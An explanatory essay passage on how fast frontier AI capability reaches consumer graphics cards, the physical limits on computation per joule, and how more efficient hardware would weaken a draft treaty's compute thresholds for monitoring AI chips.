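Epoch AI looked at models released up to August 2025 and found that open models running on a single gaming graphics card could match the best AI performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such cards, which include NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost less than 2,500 dollars.

OpenAI's o1 model scored 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. By July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, an open model with 32 billion weights from LG AI Research in South Korea, scored 74 percent. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights take up 16 gigabytes. The best models had improved by then, and Grok 4 had reached 87 percent.

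Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Small networks are also worse at recalling rare facts, which a multiple-choice science test may not reveal. A gaming card is also not very compact, since an RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts.

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. That is the wait to download comparable weights, which may still be too large to run on a small machine. At 4 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 would need about 16 times the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory.

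Prices are a rougher measure of the same trend. Epoch AI reports that the price of a token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chips improving 40 percent a year would account for only about a twofold drop over that period. The remaining factor of five or more came from some mix of smaller networks, better software, larger batches and lower profit margins, and only the first two would also help a personal device.

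If the pattern of 2025 held for a superhuman system, a desktop computer could run something similar about a year after the first one appeared in a data centre. The pattern may not hold, because a superhuman system might get much of its ability from very long chains of reasoning or from running many copies of itself, and a single graphics card would be slow at both. It might also need to store far more knowledge than 32 gigabytes can hold.

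### No minimum and no date

Physics limits how many operations a machine can do per joule or per gram, but no known law sets the number of operations that intelligence requires. The Landauer bound sets the minimum heat released per erased bit, but nobody has proved that a given level of ability requires a given number of erasures. The output sets only a trivial minimum, because each token carries at most 17 bits.

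Knowledge comes closest to having a physical minimum. A device that recalls a fact without looking it up must store that fact, and the number of bits needed doesn't depend on how good the software is. But storage hardly limits a device's size, because the device could keep rarely used facts on a microSD card and read them on demand, leaving the fast memory for the weights needed for reasoning.

The limits also don't imply a date. A ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule is the same whether engineers reach it in 2040 or never try. Forecasts have to come from trends in spending, manufacturing and software, any of which can speed up or stall. The limits do rule out some objections to such forecasts, such as the claim that thermodynamics forbids a pocket-sized machine with the brain's computing power. Even by the cautious estimate for conventional chips, 10^15 operations per second would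 take only 29 watts, and the Landauer minimum is almost a million times less power.

### Rules that look for chips or power

Smaller and more efficient hardware would weaken rules that identify AI machines by how many chips they contain or how much power they draw. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform 1.6 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw 11 kilowatts. At the conventional ceiling, the same computation would take about 54 watts, as much as a laptop. The draft multiplies a machine's speed by its precision, so a 4-bit machine at the limit could do four times as many operations per second, and at the ceiling it would draw only 13 watts. If Frank and Edwards are right about the practical limit, an 8-bit version would still need around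 900 watts. A limit on the number of chips would go out of date sooner, since two of NVIDIA's Rubin chips already exceed the capacity of 16 H100s. The draft avoids that problem by measuring operations per second, and MIRI notes that it would also restrict research into more efficient chips, but inspectors would still rely partly on power consumption to find hidden hardware. The limit is aimed at training, and 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to reach the 10^24 operations at which the draft bans a training run. Running a finished system takes far less computation, and the permitted 16 H100s already do 16 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.
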